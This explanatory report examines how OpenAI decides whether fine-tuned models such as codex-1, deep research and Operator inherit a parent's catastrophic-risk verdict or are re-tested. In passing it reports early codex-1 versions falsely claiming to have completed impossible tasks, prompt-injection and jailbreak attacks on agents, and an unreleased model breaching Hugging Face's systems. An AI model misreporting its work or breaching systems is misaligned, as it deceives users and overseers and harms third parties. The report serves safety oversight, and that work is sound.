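# Re-testing fine-tuned models for catastrophic risk: OpenAI's deep research, Codex and ChatGPT agent

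## The models, the risk framework and what it means to inherit a verdict

OpenAI often builds a new product by taking a model it already has and training it further for one kind of work, such as writing software or researching a question on the web. Before it releases a major model, OpenAI tests whether the model could help someone cause mass harm, for instance with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, and gives it a risk level. A model made by further training gets most of its abilities from the old one, so the old risk level may well still be right. But the training is meant to make the model better at something, and nobody knows beforehand how much it will also improve other abilities.

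The existing model is the parent, and the further-trained one is the derivative. A derivative inherits a verdict when OpenAI assigns it the parent's risk level without running the tests for that risk again. Running the tests on the derivative itself is a fresh evaluation. During 2025, OpenAI switched back and forth between the two approaches from one product to the next.

### Why a product may run on its own model

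A language model's weights are a very large set of numbers that determine what text it produces. Fine-tuning adjusts those numbers with more training after the main training run. In the simplest kind, the developer gives the model example answers to imitate. The products here depend mostly on reinforcement learning, in which the developer has the model attempt a task many times, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make whatever led to high scores more likely. OpenAI's reasoning models had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2025), in the safety report for its reasoning model o3, describes how such training leads a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, try different strategies and notice its own mistakes.

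Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is an example of the next step. It first ran on codex-1, a version of o3 given more reinforcement learning on real coding tasks. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the aim was for the model to write code that looks like a human colleague's, follow instructions precisely, and rerun tests until the code passes. o3 could already write code, but a product that works alone on somebody's codebase also needs habits that a chat assistant gets little practice in.

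Deep research, a ChatGPT feature that carries out long investigations on the internet, has to adjust its research as it reads. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025) also mentions extra training to resist malicious instructions planted in web pages. Later coding models differed even more from ordinary chat models. OpenAI trained GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to compress its own working history so that it could stay on one task across millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

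Although none of this training is about weapons, the practical skills it teaches may transfer to harmful uses. Persistence in debugging is useful to a hacker, and skill at searching scientific papers is useful to someone looking for a laboratory protocol. How much these skills transfer is an empirical question, so it isn't obvious whether a fine-tuned model can inherit an earlier model's verdict or needs its own tests.

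### The first scale: Low to Critical

The risk levels come from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what protections they require. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out four risk levels for each of four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, copy itself or do AI research without human direction.

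In the weapons category, for example, a model rated Low is about as useful as a textbook or a search engine. A Medium model gives existing experts meaningful help in making a known threat. A High model does the same for anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat. The Critical level includes models that give enough help for someone with no training to succeed. OpenAI admitted that these boundaries were speculative.

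OpenAI scored each model twice, once without protections such as refusals and once with them in place. It could release a model only if the second, "post-mitigation" score was Medium or below in every category, and could continue developing one only if that score was High or below. A model that scored High without protections could therefore still be released if the protections lowered its score to Medium or below.

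### The April 2025 version: High and Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this on 15 April 2025 with a shorter list and a different logic. It dropped persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks, along with most of model autonomy, to a list of areas for further research. Three tracked categories remained, each with two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches Critical if it introduces an unprecedented kind of route to such harm.

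| Tracked category | High | Critical | Protections at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Meaningful help for a novice in creating a known threat | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completing the production of a threat through connected equipment with no human involved | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automating the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devising and executing new kinds of attack from a bare goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse for external release; safeguards against a misaligned model for large-scale internal use |
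| AI self-improvement | An effect like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automated AI research, or a fivefold speed-up of progress for several months | Security controls |

The biological High threshold matters most in the cases that follow, and its wording is fairly exact. It covers help given to a "novice" in creating a known threat. A novice is someone with a basic relevant technical background, so neither a complete layperson nor a virologist. The help must be "meaningful" compared with what the same person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, including search engines and the scientific literature. By that measure, reciting a published protocol adds little, but explaining to a novice why the protocol keeps failing in the lab might add a lot.

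Under the new rules, a model that reaches High keeps that label. OpenAI no longer tries to lower the score, but it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it deploys the model. At Critical, the obligation starts during development, and the 2025 text commits OpenAI to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical in cybersecurity, the first model it has placed at that level. Two weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it had announced that it would revise the framework again.

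OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because, it said, they had played no operational part in its work. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says that the two levels may have been non-functional but that losing a scale for comparing models is regrettable. The complaint has some force for derivatives, because a parent far below High and a derivative just below it now receive the same verdict, and only the test scores show the change.

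### Who decides, and where the reasoning appears

Test results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI staff from different parts of the company. The group reviews a report on the model's capabilities and can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research. It also judges whether the safeguards are adequate. The group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. The chief executive or designee also appoints the group's members for one-year terms. A committee of the board of directors can review the final decisions, and the board can reverse them.

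The 2023 text assigned the tests to a dedicated Preparedness team. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outsiders see this process mainly through system cards, the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models. The cards cover much more than catastrophic risk. The one for o3 also reports results on refusing harmful requests, made-up facts and bias, and summarises tests by outside organisations. An addendum is a shorter report that OpenAI attaches to an earlier card, usually because the new model is a version of the old one. For major deployments, the framework commits OpenAI to publishing the scope of its testing, the capability results in each tracked category and its reasons for release, though OpenAI may redact or summarise them. These documents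 matter a lot because, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out, the framework itself contains very little about the actual tests.

### What the tests measure, and how o3 did

A released model refuses many dangerous requests, but its refusals reveal little about what it could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI therefore also tests "helpful-only" models, which are versions trained not to refuse. On long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the release version of o3 consistently refused to help with operational planning, while OpenAI found that the helpful-only version scored above 20% in every stage. OpenAI treats even these scores as a lower bound, because better prompting or further fine-tuning could bring out more capability. This caveat matters for derivatives, which are made by further fine-tuning.

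o3 is the parent in several of the cases, so its own verdict is the natural starting point. OpenAI published the card on 16 April 2025, the day after the new framework, and the Safety Advisory Group placed o3 below High in all three categories. The distance below High varied a good deal:

- In biology it was short. OpenAI wrote that several evaluations showed its models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats. On questions about what had gone wrong in a laboratory protocol, a helpful-only o3 with web access beat the median PhD scientist (42%), though no version reached the experts' consensus score of 54%.
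- In cybersecurity o3 solved 59% of professional-level hacking puzzles when allowed twelve attempts at each. It failed both simulated network attacks unless OpenAI handed it part of the solution as code.
- In AI self-improvement it reproduced 44% of a set of real code changes by OpenAI employees, but scored only 18% on replicating published AI research from scratch.

The phrase "below High" covers all three of these situations. A derivative of o3 would need a big jump to become a High risk in AI research, but perhaps quite a small one in biology. Inheriting the verdict therefore looks much safer for AI research than for biology, whatever the product is for.

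### Inherit, re-test, or do some of each

OpenAI can assess a new fine-tuned model in three ways. It can keep the parent model's verdict in every category and argue that the extra training should not have changed it. It can rerun all the tests. Or it can re-test only the categories that the training plausibly affected and inherit the other verdicts. A model fine-tuned for biologists, for example, would get new biology tests and keep its parent's level in AI self-improvement. The framework ordinarily requires no additional safety measures for a fine-tuned model whose parent was rated below High, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

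Inheriting wrongly means releasing a model that has crossed a threshold without the protections that the threshold requires. OpenAI saw this possibility early. In the 2023 framework it noted that fine-tuning may better elicit a model's capabilities in a particular risk area, and it planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse on purpose. How much damage a wrong inheritance does depends on the parent. If the parent is already at High, its safeguards can usually come along with the verdict, and the mistake matters only if the derivative has reached Critical. If the parent sits just under High, there may be nothing adequate to bring along. (o3 was a partial exception: OpenAI had put a monitor on its biological and chemical answers although the verdict did not oblige it to.)

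Needless testing wastes time and skilled labour. METR, a nonprofit that assesses dangerous capabilities, spent 15 days testing early versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Red-teamers, who deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, spent about a thousand hours on biological risks to produce the 309 unsafe conversations OpenAI used to check its monitor. Testing a derivative thoroughly may also require training a helpful-only version of it. After all this work, the derivative's scores may look just like the original model's.

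Re-testing a fine-tuned model takes less work than testing its parent did, because the question sets and expert baselines already exist. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also describes a growing suite of automated tests, which the company built because it now improves models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. These tests are comparatively quick to rerun. Expert studies and outside testing take weeks, but OpenAI can reserve them for models whose automated results look worrying.

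### The releases in order

Deep research ran on an early version of o3, but OpenAI published the deep research system card on 25 February 2025, seven weeks before o3's own. OpenAI therefore had no published o3 verdict to apply to deep research, and it rated the product on the old four-level scale. The o3 card refers back to the deep research card for both the warning about novices and the problem of models looking up test answers online.

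For the later coding models, the table lists the parents that OpenAI names in its *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) and *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025). GPT-Rosalind-6 has an addendum on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, and OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates GPT-6 Cyber to 5 November 2026. The parents listed for these two models are inferred from their names.

| Date | Release | Parent | Purpose |
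|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Deep research | Early version of o3 | Long investigations on the web |
| April 2025 | o3 | None (general reasoning model) | General use |
| May 2025 | codex-1 | o3 | Software engineering |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | o3 family | Multi-step tasks with a browser and other tools |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | GPT-5 | Coding as an agent |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Unnamed update to OpenAI's reasoning model | Very long coding tasks |
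| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2 | Large, complex coding projects |
| Autumn 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 series | Life-science research |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | GPT-6 series | Cybersecurity work as an agent |

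## What the written rules require when a model is modified

OpenAI released deep research under its 2023 framework, and every later product in the table fell under the April 2025 version. Neither version has a chapter on modified models. The 2025 version covers them in half a page on the scope of testing and one footnote.

### Which releases the 2025 framework covers

OpenAI applies the framework to "any new or updated deployment" that meets two conditions. The deployment must have a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, and there must be no existing Safeguards Report that already deals with the risks at that threshold. (A Safeguards Report is an internal document that matches each route to severe harm with the protections against it. Its companion, the Capabilities Report, holds the test results.)

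Because of the condition about existing safeguards, a derivative that scores High in biology raises no new question under this rule if its parent is already High there and has the protections for that level. OpenAI would only have to consider thresholds the parent had not reached, such as Critical in biology or High in AI self-improvement.

OpenAI lists four examples of covered deployments:

- every frontier model that it plans to release externally
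- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents that only OpenAI staff use
- any significant change in how it deploys an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing the weights or adding significant new features, if the change makes the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable"
- incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

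The footnote to the last example sets a presumption that a derivative of a parent model below High needs no "additional safety measures", whether the derivative is fine-tuned, distilled or compressed. The presumption does not cover derivatives of parents at High.

Once a release is covered, OpenAI must run all of its automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group. The rules don't allow for testing a modified model in one category and relying on the original model's results for the others. OpenAI defines the tracked categories as the ones it measures during each covered deployment. Under these rules, a modified model needs either all the tests or none, although OpenAI has often run only some of them.

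### How much is "significant", and who decides

The framework does not define a significant increase numerically. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical. But it does not use them to define a margin, for instance by requiring new tests whenever the parent model scored within ten points of a threshold.

The word "unexpectedly" in the rule's example is odd, because developers fine-tune a model expecting it to improve. Read literally, the example excludes a model whose large gain OpenAI had planned for. The general rule would still cover that model if it had a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, so OpenAI probably did not intend the literal reading.

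A harder problem is that the presumption holds until there is "reason to believe" that capability has risen, so someone has to judge whether it may have risen before running the tests, which are the obvious way to find out. The purpose of the extra training, the model's scores on ordinary product benchmarks and the parent model's distance from the threshold would all be sensible evidence, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to consider any of them.

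It is also unclear whether "additional safety measures" includes testing. If it does, OpenAI can skip both testing the derivative and adding protections; otherwise, it can skip only the protections. The footnote is in the section on the scope of testing, which favours the first reading.

The rules cover new tools as well as changes to the weights. Their examples include agentic systems and significant new features, neither of which requires changing the weights. OpenAI's biology tests are also meant to measure how well a system can work with relevant tools, such as those for ordering precursor materials online. But the presumption in the footnote covers only changes to the model itself. For a new tool there is no presumption either way, so the question is whether the old reports still apply.

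When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision. But the framework doesn't specify who decides whether a case is unclear, and a product team that feels sure its fine-tune is minor has no stated duty to ask the group. OpenAI promises to publish test results for major deployments, but it doesn't promise to announce when it has judged a release to be outside the framework. An outsider who finds no new test results may be unable to tell whether the group considered the question.

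### Three invented releases

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI wants to release three products based on a parent model much like o3, which is just below the High threshold in biology and well below it in the other categories.

Suppose OpenAI fine-tunes a model on a few thousand examples of short, friendly answers to change its style. This training adds no features and should not help anyone grow a pathogen, so the presumption applies and OpenAI can apply the parent's verdict to the new model in every category. If the parent were already rated High, OpenAI could still keep the capability verdict but would have good reason to check the safeguards again. Those safeguards may rely partly on the model's trained refusals, which even harmless fine-tuning can weaken.

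In **a browsing fine-tune**, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to make the parent better at long searches through scientific papers. The training has nothing to do with weapons, but a novice would need help finding and combining scattered technical information. The parent is already close to High in biology, so a modest gain could be enough to reach it. That seems to meet the "plausible chance" condition, and a covered model gets the full suite of tests, including those for AI research, where this one is unlikely to reach High. OpenAI could still cite the footnote and argue that it expects only a small gain, but with a parent this close to High, the argument would be weak without some measurements.

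OpenAI could leave the parent model's weights unchanged but connect it to a service that orders laboratory supplies. Whether the old Capabilities Report still applies would depend on which tools the parent had during testing. Under the framework, testers are supposed to use the best available scaffolds, meaning the software and tools around a model that let it act. The old scores cover the new product if the parent was tested with a comparable ordering tool, but not if it could only answer questions.

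In each case, deciding whether to re-test the new model requires knowing how OpenAI tested its parent model and how close the parent came to a threshold, as well as what the new product does.

### How OpenAI handled an update in August 2026

One update shows how loosely OpenAI applies these categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card dated 6 August, covers new versions of two ChatGPT models, Sol and Luna. OpenAI rated the earlier versions, released in July, High in biology and cybersecurity but below High in AI self-improvement. It gave the August versions the same ratings, based on three different kinds of evidence.

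OpenAI ran new tests in biology, and both models exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests for High. OpenAI also ran two of its three tests for Critical, and Sol scored slightly lower than in July on both. For example, Sol picked out the one protein in five that binds to a target 5.27% of the time, compared with 7.6% in July and an indicative threshold of 30%. OpenAI skipped the third test because it decides by majority, so the result could not have changed the verdict.

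OpenAI tested nearly finished versions of the models for cybersecurity risk, and argued that none of the remaining training before release was designed to improve hacking ability. It therefore applied the results from a slightly earlier version of each model to the released one.

OpenAI ran no tests of AI self-improvement, on the grounds that Sol had performed much like the July release on several general evaluations of intelligence.

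The written rule would suggest almost the reverse. The July models already had safeguards for High in biology and cybersecurity, so a High score there raised no new question. They had not reached High in AI self-improvement, yet OpenAI left that category out. The rule required the full test suite if it covered the update, and no testing otherwise. OpenAI's reasoning is still fairly sensible for two models released a month apart, because a model that has become much better at AI research should usually do better on general tests too. How reassuring this is depends on how far below High the July version was.

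### The 2023 version and its compute trigger

The 2023 framework set a lower threshold for re-testing. OpenAI committed to running its evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial" change in capability, before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a major algorithmic breakthrough. Effective compute is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods. If a new algorithm gets the same result with half the operations, each operation counts double.

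The doubling rule would rarely have required re-testing a fine-tuned model. If the extra training uses a fraction *f* of the parent's effective compute, the total grows by a factor of 1 + *f*. Extra training at a tenth of the parent's compute gives a factor of 1.1, and reaching 2 takes as much compute as the parent's entire training. Re-testing of fine-tuned models therefore depended mainly on the promise to catch any non-trivial change.

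The 2025 version has neither the number nor that promise, and OpenAI did not mention their removal among the twelve changes in its change log. There was a decent case for dropping the number, because OpenAI can now improve a model without a major new training run, so compute is a poor guide to how much the model has improved. But replacing "any non-trivial change" with "a plausible chance of reaching a threshold" loosens the requirement. A derivative can become much more capable and still need no tests, as long as nobody thinks it is near a threshold.

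The older version also gave a firmer basis for applying a parent model's results to its fine-tuned versions, because OpenAI planned to test versions fine-tuned for misuse as well. If the parent stayed below a threshold even after being trained for harm, a version trained to write tidy code would probably stay below it too. Under the 2025 text, testers try to elicit the full capabilities of the model OpenAI intends to release, with refusals removed, but the framework mentions testing fine-tuning by an attacker only for models whose weights OpenAI will release. A parent's score may therefore be weak evidence of what further training would add.

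The 2025 version was still in effect when OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the planned rewrite comes as models approach or reach the Critical thresholds, and after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

One change OpenAI had already made by then was to require its new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. Unlike the release rule, this requirement applies to a derivative of such a model while it is still in training, without anyone first having to decide whether its capabilities have increased significantly.

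### California, the European Union and Anthropic

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model "or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer such as OpenAI must include a summary of the catastrophic-risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, and their results. This duty is mainly to disclose, so if its framework calls for no new tests on a modified model, the company may have little new to report. The law also requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex could become a legal one.

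The legislature didn't define "substantially modified", so a large developer must explain in its framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require a report. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet both the Californian and the European rules, and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). The new document should contain OpenAI's explanation, but it doesn't define a substantial modification either. One passage covers when to update a model's report, but OpenAI limits it to models that fall under the EU's AI Act. In another, OpenAI says it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

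The EU rule is more exact. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It allows a developer to treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, one risk at a time, under three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause that harm.
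- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks for the risk, apart from negligible or harmless differences.
- No known difference between the two models, in their tools or safeguards for example, could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

The reference model must normally have had a full assessment. A model that qualifies is exempt from some later duties, including external evaluation. The Code lets a developer apply the reference model's result to another model only after taking some measurement, whereas OpenAI's footnote lets the company do so until it has a reason not to.

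The Code also requires a developer to update its report when the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, for example because of further training or access to new tools. When describing this duty, OpenAI mentions further training and changes in how it integrates a model into its systems. It also commits to considering an update for its most capable models every six months. It can skip that update if capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe.

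Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tried a numerical rule. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for new evaluations after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to allow for progress in fine-tuning and tools. In October 2024 Anthropic kept the factor of four but extended the interval to six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, using calendar time because it had no better way to measure what they added. Version 3.0, from February 2026, moved to company-wide Risk Reports every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish an account of how a newly released model changes the analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those in the latest report, with "significantly" again left to judgement.

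The table shows how the written rules would probably apply to the three hypothetical releases. The entries are interpretations, and a company's lawyers might well dispute some of them.

| Rule | Style fine-tune | Browsing fine-tune | New tool, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | No new tests | New tests, if the gain is more than trivial | Unclear |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No new tests | Full suite, because the parent is near High | Full suite, if the old tests lacked such a tool and a crossing is plausible |
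| SB 53 | No new report | New report, if the developer considers the change substantial | Doubtful, since the model itself is unmodified |
| EU Code | Quick benchmarks, then inherit | Fuller assessment, if the benchmarks rise | Reassess, if the tool materially changes what the model can do |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Wait for the six-month mark | The same, unless effective compute has quadrupled | The same |

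Anthropic's calendar rule treats a change of tone and a new research skill alike, but it has an advantage when a company makes one derivative after another. For example, a parent model might score 44% on a biology test with an indicative threshold of 54%. If three successive fine-tunes each add four points, the last one scores 56%. No single step looks significant, and if each model inherits its parent's classification, nobody runs the test that would reveal the crossing. The wording of OpenAI's footnote permits this, since it requires only that the parent was "previously determined" to be below High, not that OpenAI tested that parent directly. A fixed interval would eventually force a new test, as would comparing every new model with the last one OpenAI had fully tested rather than with its immediate parent.

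## Carrying the parent's verdict over by argument: codex-1 and Operator

OpenAI released codex-1 on 16 May 2025, a month after o3. It ran many new safety tests on codex-1 but published no new scores for catastrophic risk in biology, hacking or AI research. Instead, it gave codex-1 the same verdict as o3 and defended this in three short paragraphs. People often group Codex with deep research and ChatGPT agent as models that OpenAI tested afresh for catastrophic risk, but the published record doesn't support this for codex-1.

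### The tests OpenAI published

OpenAI began with its standard refusal tests, because people can chat with codex-1 even though it isn't meant for chat. The model avoided unsafe answers at least 96% of the time in every category, though in several categories it did so slightly less often than o3. It resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) about as well as o3.

The other tests were specific to a coding agent:

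- **Malware.** OpenAI trained codex-1 to refuse to develop malicious software. It refused 97% of a large set of machine-generated requests and 98% of a smaller set compiled by OpenAI's policy experts.
- **Prompt injection.** An attacker can hide instructions in the code or files that an agent reads. codex-1 ignored 98% of these attacks.
- **False claims of completion.** When early versions received an impossible task, such as changing code that didn't exist, they often claimed to have done it. OpenAI penalised this during training, and the share of cases in which the model correctly admitted failure rose from 15% to 85%.

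All of these results are about behaviour, whereas the Preparedness Framework is about capability. The jump from 15% to 85% shows that the extra training changed one behaviour drastically, though behaviour is probably easier to change than capability.

In the Preparedness section, OpenAI refers readers to the system card of the parent model, o3, for its capabilities. It argues that codex-1's additional training data emphasised human-like coding style and safety "without substantially changing its frontier capability profile". As evidence, it says codex-1 performed about as well on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, as the version of o3 it announced in December 2024. It also reports that the Safety Advisory Group found codex-1 below High in all three tracked categories.

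OpenAI may have run tests that it didn't publish, since the framework requires the full automated suite for any release it covers. But OpenAI could also have decided that codex-1 fell under the framework's presumption about derivatives of a parent below High. In that case, the group may have based its finding on little more than the argument in the addendum.

That argument starts from o3's verdict, which rests on a long list of published tests. The description of the extra training is harder to accept. Codex-1's reinforcement learning included practice at rerunning tests until the code passed, which teaches a model to make software work as well as to make it tidy. According to *Your Robot Dev Team*, codex-1 scored 75% on OpenAI's internal software tasks, while o3 scored 70% at high effort. Codex-1 ran at only medium effort (OpenAI, *Introducing Codex*, 2025). The five-point gain is modest,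 but it suggests that the training improved more than style.

### What SWE-bench measures

*SWE-bench* (2023) introduced 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that human developers had already resolved. The model receives the report or request, along with the code as it was before the developers' change, and has to write its own change. Hidden tests check that the problem is gone and that nothing else has broken. The best model in the original experiments solved 1.96% of the problems.

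Some of the problems in SWE-bench were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500, which it called SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI leaves out 23 that don't run on its own systems, so its scores are usually out of 477.

OpenAI lists this benchmark under AI self-improvement in o3's card, but it covers only the easier part of that category. A helpful-only o3 solved 71% of the problems, which OpenAI described as much simpler than the work of a competent research assistant. o3 stayed below High because it performed poorly on open-ended work, such as replicating a research paper from scratch. A derivative could improve a lot at such work without solving any more GitHub issues.

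SWE-bench is only indirect evidence about cybersecurity. Finding bugs in unfamiliar code is a useful skill for a hacker, but OpenAI's hacking tests require a model to exploit flaws, chain exploits together and move through a network, none of which SWE-bench requires. The benchmark also contains no biology, the area where o3 was closest to High.

OpenAI's argument works better as a claim about how much the training changed the model. The training was aimed at coding, so if it hardly changed the model's coding score, it probably changed the model's knowledge of virology even less. This inference is reasonable and is the best case for applying the parent's biology verdict to codex-1. But it only works if SWE-bench Verified would have registered an improvement in coding.

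A flat score on SWE-bench Verified was weaker evidence than it seemed in May 2025. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests, for example, rejected correct fixes because they expected a function with a name that the problem description never mentioned. Even a much better programmer would have gained little on these flawed problems, which number about 82 and make up 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI also found that recent models from three companies had seen some of the problems and their solutions during training. It published these findings nine months after codex-1, so the addendum could hardly have taken them into account.

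### Two models called o3

OpenAI compared codex-1 with the o3 it announced in December 2024, but its verdict was about a different model, the o3 it released in April 2025.

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a reasoning benchmark called ARC-AGI, tested both the o3 preview and the released o3. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) lists the differences that OpenAI confirmed. The preview handled only text, while the released model can also process images. The released model also has less computing power for each answer, and OpenAI fine-tuned it for chat and other products. The Decoder adds that it is smaller and has a different architecture. On ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, the preview scored 76% with low compute and 88% with high compute, while the released model scored 41% on its low setting and 53% on medium. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in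 the preview's training, which may explain part of the difference.

The two versions were much closer on SWE-bench Verified. The preview scored 71.7%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces o3 and o3 Mini reasoning models*. *How OpenAI Codex Works* gives 72.1% for codex-1 and 69.7% for the base o3. So codex-1 led the preview by 0.4 points (about two problems out of 477) and the base model by 2.4 points (about eleven problems).

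Both gaps are within sampling error. If the problems are treated as a random sample, the standard error of a score *p* on *n* problems is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about 2.1 points for a score of 72% on 477 problems. The difference between two such scores has a 95% margin of nearly six points either way, or somewhat less when both models attempt the same problems. "Similar" is therefore a fair description of either comparison, although the data would also fit a real gain of several points.

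The scoring methods probably differed as well. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI researchers gave an early o3 five tries to produce a usable change. For the released o3, OpenAI averaged the results of four tries and used its own editing tools.

The mismatch between the two versions of o3 probably didn't affect the verdict, but it leaves a gap in the argument. A model that resembles the preview in coding might not resemble the released o3 in biology or hacking. OpenAI could have closed most of this gap by citing the released model's score instead.

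### The sandbox

When OpenAI launched Codex, codex-1 worked on OpenAI's servers in a container without internet access while the model was in control. OpenAI presents this as protection against several product risks, because the agent couldn't flood a website with traffic, break into a remote server or send a user's code to an attacker.

These protections limit what people can do with codex-1 through one product, but they don't make the model less capable. A user could still copy a program out of the container and run it elsewhere, or ask the model a question about biology. OpenAI treated safeguards and capabilities separately here, as its framework does, and didn't mention the sandbox in the Preparedness section.

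On 3 June, 18 days after the launch, OpenAI began letting users give Codex internet access during tasks. If the verdict had depended on the sandbox, it would have needed a new justification at that point.

On launch day OpenAI also released a smaller model for Codex CLI, a tool that runs in a programmer's own terminal. This model was a version of o4-mini, which OpenAI had assessed alongside o3. The codex-1 addendum doesn't cover the smaller model, which OpenAI said it would update regularly.

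### Operator, before and after o3

Operator was a ChatGPT product that used a web browser by looking at screenshots, clicking and typing. OpenAI released it in January 2025 with a model built on GPT-4o, an earlier general-purpose model, and replaced that model with a version of o3 in May. OpenAI handled the risk verdict differently for each model.

OpenAI assessed the January release under its 2023 framework, starting with what the new training had added. The *Operator System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) identifies visual browsing with a keyboard and cursor as the one new frontier capability. OpenAI then chose the two tests in its framework that this skill could plausibly affect, adapted them for a model that works through a screen, and ran them on a version without safety mitigations. The model inherited GPT-4o's ratings of Medium for persuasion and Low for cybersecurity.

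One test measured whether the agent could use outside biology resources, such as design software and suppliers. Operator succeeded 1% of the time. Its success rates on the three tasks OpenAI calls representative were 0%, 20% and 100%, so the full set must have contained many more failures, unless OpenAI scored it in some other way. The other test covered autonomous replication, including whether the agent could obtain money and computing power. Operator could often rent a powerful server online but did badly at tasks that involved code or a terminal, even with more detailed prompts. OpenAI rated Operator Low on both tests.

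Many of these failures happened because Operator misread long strings of characters, such as DNA sequences and passwords for online services. It read them from the screen when it could have copied and pasted them. A Low rating that depends on a weakness like this is valid for the model OpenAI tested, but might not be valid for a successor that reads screens better.

OpenAI released the successor, o3 Operator, on 23 May, a week after codex-1. In an addendum, OpenAI (2025) states that the model inherits o3's "Below High" level in all three categories of the new framework because it had minimal additional training, has no native access to a coding environment or terminal, and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's biology tests. So OpenAI did take a new measurement in the category where o3 was closest to High, but it published no scores.

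The training argument is stronger for o3 Operator than for codex-1. The extra data included examples of when to refuse a request and when to ask the user for confirmation, which seem unlikely to teach a model to hack. o3 Operator's lack of a terminal is weaker evidence, since it limits use in the same way as the Codex sandbox. OpenAI also acknowledges that o3 Operator inherits o3's coding abilities. Even without a terminal, it may be able to reach a coding environment through the browser, since one of the January biology tasks had Operator run a code notebook on a web page.

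The biology result is hard to interpret without the scores. OpenAI doesn't say whether it tested a helpful-only version of o3 Operator. If it tested the release version, the model may have scored lower simply because it refused more questions, especially after extra training on refusals. OpenAI also doesn't report repeating the January test of biology tools, which it had chosen because computer use might affect the result. o3 was better at interpreting images than GPT-4o, so the old 1% result was a poor guide to the new model.

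| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | Autonomy or AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | One adapted test, with results | Inherited from GPT-4o | One adapted test, with results |
| codex-1 (May 2025) | Inherited from o3 | Inherited from o3 | Inherited from o3, citing similar SWE-bench scores |
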